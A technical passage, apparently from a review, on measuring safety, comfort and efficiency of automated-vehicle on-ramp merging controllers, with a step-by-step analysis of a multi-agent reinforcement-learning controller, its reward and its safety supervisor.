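| 20 m gap, closing at 5 m/s | 4 s | 0.625 m/s² | 0.8 s |
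| 3 m gap, equal speeds | undefined | 0 | 0.12 s |

If the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the 3-metre gap disappears in one second, about the time a driver needs to react.

TTC is often undefined because the follower is no faster than the vehicle ahead. This was true of 51 percent of the 745,540 car-following observations that Laughter (2026) analysed in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, using drone recordings of an expressway in Nanjing where partial lanes force vehicles to merge. Laughter calculated that if the vehicle ahead braked at 6 m/s² and the follower carried on for one second before braking equally hard, the two would collide in 14.7 percent of all observations. The figure was 14.3 percent among observations that a TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds classes as safe, so passing the TTC test was little indication of whether a follower could cope with sudden braking. Both collision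 figures depend on the assumed braking and reaction time, unlike the share of observations in which TTC is undefined.

There is no agreed threshold for a dangerous TTC either. Laughter lists thresholds of 1.25 seconds for weaving sections, 1.5 seconds for real-time conflict prediction and 4 seconds for a measure that adds up exposure over time, all from earlier research. Ibork and colleagues penalise their CAVs at 1.2 seconds or less, but the study they cite for this number concerns drivers' preferred time headway, not TTC. Pan and colleagues instead penalise a CAV that gets within 4 metres of the vehicle ahead. At 25 m/s, a CAV could follow at 5 metres, a headway of 0.2 seconds, without incurring that penalty.

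Ordinary TTC also requires one vehicle to be ahead of the other in the same lane, but merging vehicles may be in neighbouring lanes on converging paths. A two-dimensional version handles this by projecting the outlines of both vehicles along their relative motion until they touch. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviewed 56 sources on intersection and urban-corridor safety and concluded that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict. It recommends ordinary TTC for vehicles following one another and the two-dimensional version for crossing paths.

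Post-encroachment time also suits crossing paths. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines it as the time between one road user leaving the zone where their paths cross and the other arriving. If the front of a mainline car reaches the merging point 0.8 seconds after the rear of a merging car clears it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. For two cars at the same steady speed, this is the time headway just after the merge. Salah and colleagues point out that the value is known only after the event, so researchers can use it to judge a merge but a CAV cannot use it to avoid a collision. Pan and colleagues placed simulated sensors in the merging zone to record post-encroachment time and the lowest TTC, although their safety results are collision rates.

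A simulator provides exact positions and speeds, but real sensor measurements contain errors, and TTC is very sensitive to small errors when the closing speed is low. With a gap of 20 metres and a true closing speed of 1 m/s, TTC is 20 seconds, but an error of up to 0.5 m/s in either direction can give any value from 13 to 40 seconds. Salah and colleagues therefore consider roadside laser measurements ready for use in control only after filtering has smoothed them.

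### Do near-collisions predict crashes?

Hard braking on real roads appears to be a useful warning sign of crashes. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of hard-braking records with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight intersections with traffic lights. Intersections with more hard braking tended to have more of these crashes, and the link was strong for braking that began more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), by researchers at Google, compares hard-braking events from the company's Android Auto platform with police-reported collisions on road segments in California and Virginia. The researchers' model accounted for road type, speed, slope and distance from ramps, and they present hard braking as a valid indicator of a segment's crash risk.

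It is harder to estimate crash risk from TTC. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that the relation between near-collisions and crashes varies with location, threshold and study design. It concludes that surrogate measures can rank situations by severity but can't reliably give the absolute risk of a crash.

Simulated near-collisions are also difficult to use because the simulated drivers must get into and out of danger as people do. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested this at five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each intersection and recorded the lowest two-dimensional TTC in every conflict. They then estimated crash frequency by extrapolating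 from low TTCs to a TTC of zero, using extreme value theory, which estimates the frequency of rare events from less extreme ones. Police records for 2021 to 2023 gave the real crash rates.

One set of simulated drivers came from a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. The predictions fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the real crash rate at all five intersections when the researchers analysed each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, and at three when they pooled the five hours. The test was not very demanding, because there were few real crashes and the intervals were wide. At one intersection, any prediction between 0.01 and 1.86 crashes a year counted as correct.

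The other drivers followed the Wiedemann model, an older car-following formula, with SUMO's default settings. Every prediction based on them was zero or statistically invalid, as was every prediction based on IDM with default settings. Earlier researchers got usable predictions from the Wiedemann model only after calibrating it to vehicle paths recorded at the intersections they studied. Merging studies often use IDM drivers without this calibration. A low TTC count in such a study may show that a controller keeps its distance from IDM drivers, but it is poor evidence about crashes on a real ramp.

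Counting simulated crashes worked even worse. The Wiedemann and IDM drivers never crashed. The machine-learning drivers had no crashes at some intersections, but at another they crashed at a rate equivalent to 47,304 a year, where the police had recorded fewer than three a year. Liu, Prato and Markkula attribute this to the training data, which contained many close calls but hardly any crashes.

### Comfort

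Passengers feel acceleration as a push against the seat or the belt, and jerk as a change in that push. The most direct evidence on how much they tolerate comes from de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*. They put 23 people in a moving car simulator, had them close their eyes, and gave each of them 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and sideways. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk went up to 15 m/s³. The participants rated their discomfort with numbers, which they later matched to seven verbal labels. For smooth forward pushes at a typical jerk of 8 m/s³, the ratings gave these limits:

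| Rating | Peak forward acceleration |
|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.28 m/s² |
| Very good | up to 0.56 m/s² |
| Good | up to 0.89 m/s² |
| So-so | up to 1.23 m/s² |
| Bad | up to 1.89 m/s² |
| Very bad | up to 2.12 m/s² |
| Terrible | above 2.12 m/s² |

The limits are 0.10 m/s² lower for backward acceleration, which passengers feel under braking, and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways acceleration, as in a lane change. The boundary for "terrible" is an extrapolation because it lies slightly above the strongest acceleration in the experiment.

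Jerk had a much smaller effect, and on average higher jerk unexpectedly went with less discomfort. This was the pattern for 12 participants, while 6 felt more discomfort at higher jerk. The probable reason is that, at a given peak acceleration, a push with higher jerk has to be shorter. A smooth 2 m/s² push lasts about 1.6 seconds at a jerk of 8 m/s³ and 0.8 seconds at 15 m/s³. Some participants said afterwards that the briefest pushes hardly bothered them, while others disliked the stronger kick. De Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that high jerk makes a ride worse, particularly as they did not test the very abrupt changes in emergency braking. Their results do suggest that jerk alone, the comfort measure Pan and colleagues use, is a weak guide to comfort.

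De Winkel and colleagues' simulator experiment probably overstates discomfort for passengers who can see the road, since several participants said that not knowing what was coming was unpleasant. *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026) studied 41 passengers in a real automated vehicle on a test track. The vehicle braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s² for crosswalks and blind intersections. Passengers generally preferred the two lower rates, although 2.5 m/s² would be "terrible" on de Winkel and colleagues' scale. They accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view unexpectedly. Passengers in a merging CAV may therefore tolerate harder braking than the simulator ratings imply if they can see the reason for it.

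Official standards allow far harsher driving than either group of passengers liked. ISO 22179, a standard for adaptive cruise control, caps acceleration at 2 to 4 m/s² depending on speed, braking at 3.5 to 5 m/s², and braking jerk at 2.5 to 5 m/s³. De Winkel and colleagues note that it gives no empirical grounds for these limits. They also tested the vibration model in ISO 2631, a standard on how vibration and shock affect people, and found that it explained only about a quarter of the variation in a typical participant's ratings.

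Ibork and colleagues cite de Winkel and colleagues for a comfortable limit of 1.47 m/s² and an acceptable limit of 2.12 m/s². But 1.47 m/s² is the top of the acceptable range in a 1976 survey of public transport, and 2.12 m/s² is the boundary between "very bad" and "terrible". Ibork and colleagues train their CAVs with a reward that applies a comfort penalty only above 2.6 m/s².

The way a study summarises a journey matters as much as the limit it chooses. Mean absolute jerk adds up every rise and fall in acceleration and divides the total by the duration of the trip. Suppose a CAV drives steadily for two minutes apart from one hard brake at 6 m/s². Its acceleration changes by 6 m/s² when the braking starts and by another 6 m/s² when it ends, so its mean jerk is 12/120, or 0.1 m/s³, whether the brakes come on in a tenth of a second or a full second. A second CAV's acceleration drifts from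 +0.2 to −0.2 m/s² and back every four seconds. Its passengers would barely notice, but its mean jerk is 0.2 m/s³, twice that of the first CAV.

Cheng and colleagues report root-mean-square acceleration, which gives more weight to hard braking but still averages over the trip. In de Winkel and colleagues' experiment, a model based on peak acceleration explained 75 percent of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, compared with 57 percent for one based on root-mean-square acceleration. The highest values, or how often a CAV exceeds a limit, therefore better indicate how comfortable the ride is. Ibork and colleagues come closer to reporting these by plotting the vehicles whose acceleration varied most, but they show only one mainline and one ramp vehicle at each of three moments.

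A CAV can also keep its own ride comfortable by making the drivers behind it brake. In the earlier IDM example, the car that merged 15 metres ahead of a mainline driver had no acceleration or jerk, but the driver behind had to brake at 4.0 m/s², harder than Carlowitz and colleagues' passengers experienced in any test. IDM exaggerates such reactions, and a driver who chooses to brake is better prepared than a passenger with closed eyes. Even so, a comfort score that covers only CAVs rewards a controller for making human drivers brake instead. Measuring the peak deceleration of the human-driven vehicles behind each merge would reveal this braking.

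### Efficiency

Merging studies use at least seven measures of efficiency:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Throughput | Vehicles per hour that pass a point downstream of the merge |
| Mean speed | Average speed of the vehicles on a stretch of road |
| Travel time | Time a vehicle takes to cover the stretch |
| Delay | Travel time minus the time the trip would take on an empty road |
| Queue length | Number of consecutive vehicles below a chosen speed |
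| Merging success rate | Share of ramp vehicles that merge without crashing or stopping |
| Recovery time | Time until throughput returns to a set share of its earlier level after a disturbance |

Throughput is the measure closest to what a road operator wants, but it differs between controllers only when demand approaches or exceeds capacity. In lighter traffic, every vehicle that arrives soon leaves, so throughput equals demand.

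The same time saving is a larger percentage of delay than of travel time. Pan and colleagues report that, with 900 vehicles an hour, all of them CAVs, their controller cut average travel time by 10 percent compared with a rule-based one, from 780 to 700 seconds. If these times cover the whole 10-kilometre road, a vehicle at the desired speed of 30 m/s would need 333 seconds, so delay, the time beyond that, fell from 447 to 367 seconds, or by 18 percent.

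Queue length depends on the speed below which a vehicle counts as queuing. Ibork and colleagues set it at 2 m/s, while Liu, Cai and colleagues record a "waiting event" below 3 m/s. Merging vehicles in one of the congested field studies described earlier averaged 2.5 m/s. A line of cars moving steadily at that speed would count as waiting under the 3 m/s threshold but not as a queue under the 2 m/s threshold.

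Mean speed is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose there are 80 vehicles on the mainline and 20 on the ramp. With one controller, everyone merges and travels at 20 m/s. With another, the ramp vehicles stand still and the mainline vehicles travel at 28 m/s because no merging traffic slows them. The mean speed of all 100 vehicles is then 22.4 m/s, higher than with the first controller, even though nobody has merged. If the study leaves out the ramp, the mean rises to 28 m/s. Ibork and colleagues measure efficiency as the mean speed of vehicles on the highway segment, so their efficiency results have to be read alongside their merging success rate.

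Average travel time has a similar weakness if it covers only completed trips. Suppose 90 vehicles finish in 300 seconds and 10 are still on the ramp after 900 seconds. The average for completed trips is 300 seconds, but the average for all vehicles is already 360 and still rising. Crashes can distort the figures too, because crashed vehicles don't block the road in SUMO by default. Reporting ramp and mainline vehicles separately, and including those that crash or never finish, would remove most of these distortions.

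### When the measures conflict

Ibork and colleagues' comparison of four controllers shows that a controller can do well on safety and badly on speed, or the reverse. With CAVs making up 60 percent of traffic, only 0.07 percent of them collided under a controller that only opened gaps, but traffic moved at just 9.1 m/s. A controller that also changed lanes, using information from the merging zone alone, reached 22.4 m/s, and 6.2 percent of its CAVs collided. (The text of the paper gives 4.5 percent for the same case.) On their 320-metre road, the faster controller saved each vehicle about 21 seconds, but roughly 6 more CAVs in every 100 crashed. It scores better on efficiency, though no road operator would accept so many extra crashes for that time saving.

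A controller can improve both speed and safety. Z-Merge, Ibork and colleagues' controller, was slightly faster than the controller with the most collisions and had fewer than half as many collisions. Liu, Cai and colleagues also improved both in most of their tests. In one exception, with 30 vehicles and half the lanes closed, average speed rose from 9.3 to 14.4 m/s while the rate of safety-critical events stayed at 20 percent. In another, a simpler version of their controller raised speed from 12.7 to 15.3 m/s, but the event rate also rose, from 9.2 to 14 percent.

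Comfort can also conflict with safety, as it did in Lin and colleagues' tests with a higher jerk penalty, because avoiding a crash sometimes takes hard braking. When a study combines all the measures into one score, readers can't see these trade-offs, since a gain in speed or smoothness can offset extra crashes. Reporting each measure separately lets readers apply their own priorities.

### How many runs would show human-level safety?

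A controller that finishes all its test runs without a collision may still have a collision rate above zero. If the true probability of a collision in each run is p, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 runs without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 3 percent. After 1,000, the upper bound is 0.3 percent. For the roughly 19,000 collision-free merges in Lin and colleagues' study, it is about 0.016 percent, or one merge in 6,300. These bounds assume independent runs, so 1,000 vehicles in one simulated traffic jam don't count as 1,000 runs.

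Human drivers set a much higher standard. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US figure of about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles, or 2.1 per million miles (1.3 per million kilometres). If each run covers one kilometre, a controller would need about 2.3 million runs without a collision to show with 95 percent confidence that its crash rate is no higher. With one collision, it would need about 3.6 million. Lin and colleagues' test, one of the larger ones, is about 120 times too small.

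This benchmark is only approximate for a merge. It covers all kinds of roads and leaves out unreported minor crashes, whereas a simulator can count every contact. A kilometre with an on-ramp is probably more dangerous than an average kilometre. If it were ten times as dangerous, 230,000 collision-free runs would be enough, which is still about twelve times as many as Lin and colleagues had.

Comparisons on real roads cover distances of this order or larger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies of Waymo's driverless cars by Kusano and colleagues. In the earlier study, over 7.1 million miles (11.4 million kilometres), the cars' rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent below the human benchmark, and their rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80 percent below it. The researchers needed 56.7 million miles for the later study, which split the crashes into eleven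 types.

Collisions are far more common in simulated merges. In Ibork and colleagues' tests with 60 percent CAVs, 2.66 percent of the CAVs controlled by Z-Merge collided on a 320-metre road, or about 83,000 CAVs per million kilometres. That is roughly 30,000 times the US rate, which is about 2.6 vehicles per million kilometres if each crash involves two vehicles. In Pan and colleagues' heaviest traffic, with no human drivers, the best result was a collision in 2.5 percent of merges, or about one every 20 days for a commuter who merges twice a day.

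Rates this high can still be used to rank controllers within one simulator. Pan and colleagues simulated five hours of traffic with ten random seeds, or about 9,000 merges in each heavy-traffic condition. Their controller's collision rate of 2.5 percent means about 225 collisions, compared with about 470 for the rule-based controller at 5.2 percent. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. More runs would make the comparison more precise, but they could not show that the improvement would carry over to real traffic, where crashes are thousands of times rarer and often begin with mistakes that IDM drivers never make.

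## A learned merging controller, step by step

The first learned merging controllers drove one car and treated all other traffic as part of its surroundings. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) trained a car to enter traffic moving at about 5 m/s, with some gaps under 2 metres, where it could often merge only if another driver yielded. The car used each nearby driver's movements to estimate how likely that driver was to yield. It collided in about 0.6 percent of 1,000 test runs, compared with 2 percent for a version without the estimate.

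In Lin and colleagues' tests with a single CAV, the small jerk penalty cut mean jerk by 73 percent, from 5.68 to 1.52 m/s³, without causing collisions. *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging* (Lubars, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared a learned policy with a planner. The learned policy merged faster and more smoothly. The planner never crashed, whereas the learned policy crashed in 0.2 to 0.8 percent of 4,000 runs, and in up to 85 percent when the traffic differed from its training traffic.

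Chen and colleagues trained several CAVs together, on both the ramp and the mainline, so that a mainline CAV could learn to make room for a merging one. Their design, first released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, became a common starting point. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of adding a safety supervisor to a standard multi-agent learner and, like Chen's design, limits each vehicle's view to a few neighbours.

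### The test road

The simulated road is 520 metres long. A merge lane begins 320 metres from the start and runs beside the mainline for 100 metres. Vehicles start at random from 12 points on the ramp and the mainline, all in the first 220 metres, at 27 to 29 m/s. There are three traffic settings:

| Setting | CAVs | Human-driven vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–3 | 1–3 | 2–6 |
| Medium | 2–4 | 2–4 | 4–8 |
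| Hard | 4–6 | 3–5 | 7–11 |

An episode, meaning one simulated attempt, ends after 100 control steps (20 seconds) or at the first collision. All the vehicles are on the road from the start. Because no new vehicles arrive to build up a queue, the experiment cannot show whether the CAVs prevent a capacity drop. Chen and colleagues use average speed as an indicator of throughput.

### Observing and choosing an action

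Every 0.2 seconds, each CAV receives 25 numbers, five for each of five vehicles. The vehicles are the CAV itself and up to four neighbours within 150 metres: those directly ahead and behind in its own lane and in the adjacent lane. The numbers encode whether each vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in those two directions. Positions and speeds are relative to the CAV.

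The observation does not include acceleration, and the network has no memory of earlier steps. It therefore cannot distinguish a mainline car that has just begun to brake from one holding its speed until the difference in speed becomes noticeable. The CAV also receives no estimate of who will yield, unlike the car in the 2019 study by Bouton and colleagues.

The CAV then picks one of five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, speed up, slow down, or carry on as before. Conventional controllers turn that decision into steering and throttle. At 25 m/s, the CAV travels 5 metres between decisions.

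The network first processes presence, position and speed separately, then combines them in a layer of 128 units. One output, the actor, gives each action a score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an action = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all five actions

The CAV draws its action at random from these probabilities, so during training it sometimes tries actions that the policy currently rates poorly. Some actions are invalid, such as turning left from the leftmost lane. Action masking prevents the CAV from choosing them by replacing their scores with a value around −100 million, which makes their probabilities practically zero. If all five scores are equal, each action has a 20 percent chance without masking. For a CAV in the leftmost lane that is already at its maximum speed, masking removes two actions, and the other three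 have a 33 percent chance each.

The mask blocks only lane changes into lanes that do not exist and speed changes beyond the allowed range. This keeps the controller from training on invalid actions, but the mask ignores other vehicles, so a CAV can still choose to steer into the car beside it.

### The reward, worked through

After each step, the CAV receives a reward with four parts:

reward = 200 × collision + 1 × speed + 4 × headway + 4 × merging

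The merging part penalises time spent on the merge lane. Consider a CAV travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead and 80 metres along the 100-metre merge lane:

| Part | Formula | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −1 after a collision, otherwise 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Speed | (v − 10) / 20, at most 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Headway | ln(distance / 1.2v) | −0.18 | 4 | −0.73 |
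| Merging | −exp(−(x − L)² / 10L) | −0.67 | 4 | −2.68 |
| Total | | | | −2.9 |

Here x is the distance the CAV has covered on the merge lane and L is the lane's length. The speed formula gives 0 at 10 m/s and 1 at 30 m/s. An earlier version of the paper started the scale at 20 m/s, which would change the 0.50 to 0 and the total to −3.4.

Most of the penalty comes from the merging part, which rises steeply towards the end of the lane. It is −0.3 at the halfway point, −2.7 at 80 metres and −4 at the end. It is meant to keep CAVs from waiting on the ramp until they have to stop.

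The penalty for a collision is 200, equal to the penalty for 69 steps like this one, or about 14 seconds. If forcing a merge saves the CAV one second at −2.9 per step, it avoids about 14 points of penalty, so on these numbers it increases the expected reward as long as the collision risk is below about 7 percent. In the earlier example from Lin and colleagues' reward, the limit was 13 percent for a saving of three seconds.

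As published, the formula gives a CAV at a fixed gap a higher score for driving more slowly, although the stated aim is to maximise throughput. The headway part is negative when the time headway is below 1.2 seconds and positive above that, with no upper limit. With 60 metres of clear road ahead, a CAV that slows from 30 to 20 m/s loses 0.5 points for speed but gains 1.6 for headway.

Chen and colleagues tested several values of the collision weight. At a weight of 10, the collision rate was 0.1. At weights of 100 and above, it was 0. Average speed fell as the weight rose. The result at 10 makes sense because a collision then carries no larger a penalty than three or four steps near the end of the merge lane, and it also ends the episode, which prevents further penalties.

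A safety supervisor, described below, was probably running throughout the weight test, so the test does not show the effect of the weight alone. At a weight of 200, there were no collisions and the average speed was 24.08 m/s, exactly the figures for medium traffic with an eight-step supervisor. Without the supervisor, the same learner had a collision rate of 0.07 and averaged 20.3 m/s. If the supervisor was running, then a heavy collision penalty was not enough to prevent crashes on its own, and the supervisor could not fully protect a policy trained with too small a collision penalty.

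### Whose reward counts

If each CAV learned only from its own reward, nothing in a mainline CAV's reward would encourage it to slow down for a CAV on the ramp. An alternative is a global reward, averaged over all CAVs, but this makes it hard to determine how much each vehicle contributed to the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Chen and colleagues use a local reward instead. Each CAV receives the average of its own reward and those of neighbouring CAVs. Suppose a mainline CAV lets a neighbouring CAV merge, ending that neighbour's penalty of 2.7 per step. If the two average only with each other, the mainline CAV gains 1.35 per step. With a global reward and six CAVs on the road, it would gain only 0.45, and changes in the rewards of the other four CAVs, which it may not have influenced, would make that gain harder to detect.

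In easy traffic, with at most three CAVs, the global reward worked reasonably well. In medium and hard traffic, training succeeded only with the local reward. Because the comparison changes only the reward, it is good evidence for the local version on this road. However, the local reward ignores delays a CAV causes beyond its immediate neighbours. It also leaves human-driven vehicles out of the average, so a CAV is not directly penalized for making a human driver brake hard.

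### From reward to policy

The network's second output is the critic, which here estimates V, the expected return from a situation rather than from a particular action in it. Training compares what happened in a step with what the critic expected:

advantage = r + γ·V(next situation) − V(present situation)

The discount factor γ is 0.99. If the critic values the current situation at −10 and the next at −6, the step worked out above has an advantage of −2.9 − 5.9 + 10, or about 1.2. The reward was negative, but the step went better than expected, so training makes the chosen action more likely in similar situations. A negative advantage makes it less likely. Training also adjusts the critic to reduce its error and adds a small bonus for spreading out the action probabilities, which keeps the policy from favoring one action too strongly too early.

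All the CAVs use the same policy network, an arrangement called parameter sharing. Each CAV records its own experience, and training uses all the records to update the shared network, so six CAVs provide six training samples per step. The number of CAVs can change from one episode to the next because an added CAV only needs a copy of the network. Ramp and mainline CAVs behave differently only because they receive different observations.

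The actor and the critic also share their early layers. When Chen and colleagues used separate networks instead, rewards were lower and varied more in all three traffic settings. They argue that a separate actor learns little until its critic is reasonably accurate, whereas an actor that shares layers benefits from what the critic has already learned about the traffic.

Training ran for 2 million steps (about 20,000 episodes) with three random seeds, which determine the random events in a simulation. The code is public, and Chen's *MARL_CAVs* lists the seeds so that others can repeat the training.

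### Starting with easier traffic

For hard traffic, the researchers started from policies trained in the easier settings, a method known as curriculum learning. Training progressed faster and ended with higher rewards and speeds than training from scratch.

A merging controller may need to train in sparse traffic before it trains in dense traffic. When Bouton and colleagues trained a car in dense traffic from the beginning in their 2019 study, it learned to stand still on the merge lane. The reward was 1 for a completed merge and −1 for a collision, so an untrained car that crashed in more than half its attempts had a negative expected return, while a car that never moved got zero. In sparser traffic, enough attempts succeed for the car to learn that merging gives a higher return than waiting. They therefore trained it first with 5 to 12 cars on a 150-metre road and then moved it to denser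 traffic.

A curriculum can also make the other drivers harder to deal with. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) trained a series of increasingly sophisticated drivers, each among drivers from the levels below it. Standard reinforcement learning failed to find a good strategy in the same traffic, where gaps were around 2 metres. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments* (Lin) increased the errors in the vehicles' observations step by step and reports a success rate of over 70 percent at a multi-lane on-ramp. That beat the standard learners in the same test, but nearly 30 percent of attempts could still have failed.

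### The priority-based supervisor

Action masking does not stop a CAV from choosing a dangerous action, so Chen and colleagues added a supervisor, a safety layer that checks each chosen action before the CAV carries it out. The supervisor deals with the CAVs one at a time, so for six CAVs with five actions each, it has at most 30 actions to check. Checking every combination of their actions would take too long, since there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations.

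It starts with the CAV that has the least room for error. Each CAV gets a priority score:

priority = p_m + p_d + p_h + a small random number

The first part, p_m, is 0.5 for a CAV on the merge lane and 0 for any other. The second, p_d, is the fraction of the merge lane the CAV has already used. The third, p_h, is the headway formula from the reward with its sign reversed, so a shorter headway gives a higher score. The random number only breaks ties. For three CAVs, the scores come out as follows:

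| CAV | p_m | p_d | p_h | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge lane, 80 m along, 20 m headway at 20 m/s | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 1.48 |
| Mainline, 15 m headway at 25 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mainline, 5 m headway at 25 m/s | 0 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Merging CAVs usually come first, but a mainline CAV that is following dangerously closely can overtake them in the list.

For the CAV at the top of the list, the supervisor predicts the next T steps of traffic. It assumes that the CAV carries out its chosen action, that human drivers follow IDM and MOBIL, and that the other CAVs repeat their last actions. If the CAV's predicted path comes too close to another vehicle's at any step, the supervisor replaces the action with whichever other valid action keeps the largest minimum distance. After settling the first CAV's action, it treats that CAV's path as fixed and moves on to the next CAV in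 the list.

The supervisor picks the best action available, but that action may still lead to a crash. It also chooses whether to speed up, slow down or carry on based only on the distance to the vehicle ahead, so it can make a CAV brake when another vehicle is close behind.

The researchers suggest running these checks on a roadside computer. The CAVs would send it their chosen actions and get back approved ones within a single 0.2-second step. The policy itself needs no central controller, but the supervised system would need one and a fast two-way radio link.

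The supervisor also runs during training. When it replaces an action, the CAV records the replacement and learns from its result. Fewer episodes end in an early crash, so the CAVs gain more experience of complete merges, and training progressed faster in all three settings. However, a policy protected this way may be exposed to fewer of its own mistakes and come to rely on the supervisor.

### How far ahead to look

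The supervisor's effect depends on T, the number of steps it predicts. If each step is one 0.2-second control step, the tested values of T correspond to predicting 0.6 to 2.8 seconds ahead.

| T | Time ahead | Collision rate, medium | Speed, medium | Collision rate, hard | Speed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | – | 0.07 | 20.30 m/s | 0.16 | 21.71 m/s |
| 3 | 0.6 s | 0.03 | 24.22 m/s | 0.14 | 22.52 m/s |
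| 6 | 1.2 s | 0.01 | 24.61 m/s | 0.03 | 22.56 m/s |
| 7 | 1.4 s | 0 | 24.13 m/s | 0 | 22.58 m/s |
| 8 | 1.6 s | 0 | 24.08 m/s | 0 | 22.73 m/s |
| 9 | 1.8 s | 0 | 24.19 m/s | 0 | 23.01 m/s |

For T from 10 to 14, collisions in hard traffic returned at rates of 0.03 to 0.05.

A supervisor with a short horizon reacts too late. If a CAV is closing on the vehicle ahead at 8 m/s, a supervisor with a horizon of T = 3 detects the coming collision when the gap is about 4.8 metres, and avoiding it then takes braking of 6.7 m/s². With T = 8, it detects the collision at 12.8 metres, and braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough.

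A longer horizon should give even more warning, but the predictions become less accurate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about human drivers. However, the 5 percent random noise in how those drivers drive seems too small to explain it fully. Even if a human driver braked at 6 m/s² and the 5 percent error was always in the same direction, the predicted position would be off by only 1.2 metres after 2.8 seconds.

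The assumption that other CAVs repeat their last actions could do more harm. If a CAV's predicted acceleration is off by 1 m/s², the position error is 1.3 metres after 1.6 seconds and 3.9 metres after 2.8 seconds, close to the length of a car. The supervisor then predicts conflicts that would not happen and replaces good actions with unnecessary ones. Chen and colleagues call this overly conservative behaviour, but too much caution can be dangerous on a merge lane, because a CAV that keeps rejecting gaps reaches the end of the lane before merging.

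With a suitable horizon, the CAVs learned to cooperate. In one recorded run, a mainline CAV began to slow down about 5 seconds after the start, while a CAV on the ramp accelerated towards the space ahead of the mainline CAV. About 2.4 seconds later, the ramp CAV had merged and was gaining speed. The mainline CAV stayed slow until the gap between them was large enough, then sped up too. No one had programmed this sequence, although the merging penalty and the local reward both encourage it.

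### How much better than other methods?

Chen and colleagues compared their supervised controller, with T at 8, with model predictive control (MPC) and three other learned controllers. The three learners, MAA2C, MAACKTR and MAPPO, are all multi-agent versions of standard actor-critic methods and differ mainly in how they update the policy. The table adds the new controller without its supervisor, which the published comparison leaves out:

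| Controller | Collision rate, medium | Speed, medium | Collision rate, hard | Speed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.26 | 24.50 m/s | 0.50 | 24.37 m/s |
| MAA2C | 0.08 | 19.33 m/s | 0.52 | 19.68 m/s |
| MAACKTR | 0.12 | 21.94 m/s | 0.18 | 18.19 m/s |
| MAPPO | 0.02 | 24.00 m/s | 0.34 | 22.41 m/s |
| New controller, no supervisor | 0.07 | 20.30 m/s | 0.16 | 21.71 m/s |
| New controller, supervisor | 0 | 24.08 m/s | 0 | 22.73 m/s |

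Most of the supervised controller's large apparent advantage comes from its supervisor, which none of the other learners had. Those learners also all trained with the global reward. Without its supervisor, the new controller crashed about as often as MAACKTR in hard traffic, though it drove faster. In medium traffic, MAPPO had fewer collisions and a higher speed than the unsupervised controller. The supervisor could in principle check the actions of any of these learners, but the comparison does not show how MAPPO would perform under the same supervision.

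The new learner does have an advantage of its own in hard traffic. It crashed in 16 percent of runs, compared with 52 percent for MAA2C, the most similar learner. The local reward probably explains part of that difference. Curriculum learning may explain some of the rest, since the description of the other learners does not mention it.

The competing methods' results also depend heavily on the test. *MAPPO-PIS* (2024), a paper on a later merging controller, tested two of the same methods, MAA2C and MAACKTR, and reported collision rates of only 0.01 in easy traffic and about 0.02 in hard traffic. The two studies' settings may differ, so this does not prove that the earlier rates were wrong. However, the 0.52 rate for MAA2C comes from one particular setup and is weak evidence of how the method performs in general.

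Model predictive control was also at a disadvantage, because the version in the comparison treated each vehicle as a point and assumed that human drivers on the mainline would hold their speed, while the simulated drivers reacted to traffic and the vehicles steered like real cars. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simplified vehicle model may have caused the poor results. In Lubars and colleagues' tests, a planner of the same general type had no crashes, even though it also used a simplified model of other drivers. But that planner had an easier task, controlling only one car in slower traffic, and they tuned it more thoroughly, choosing its settings from hundreds of combinations.

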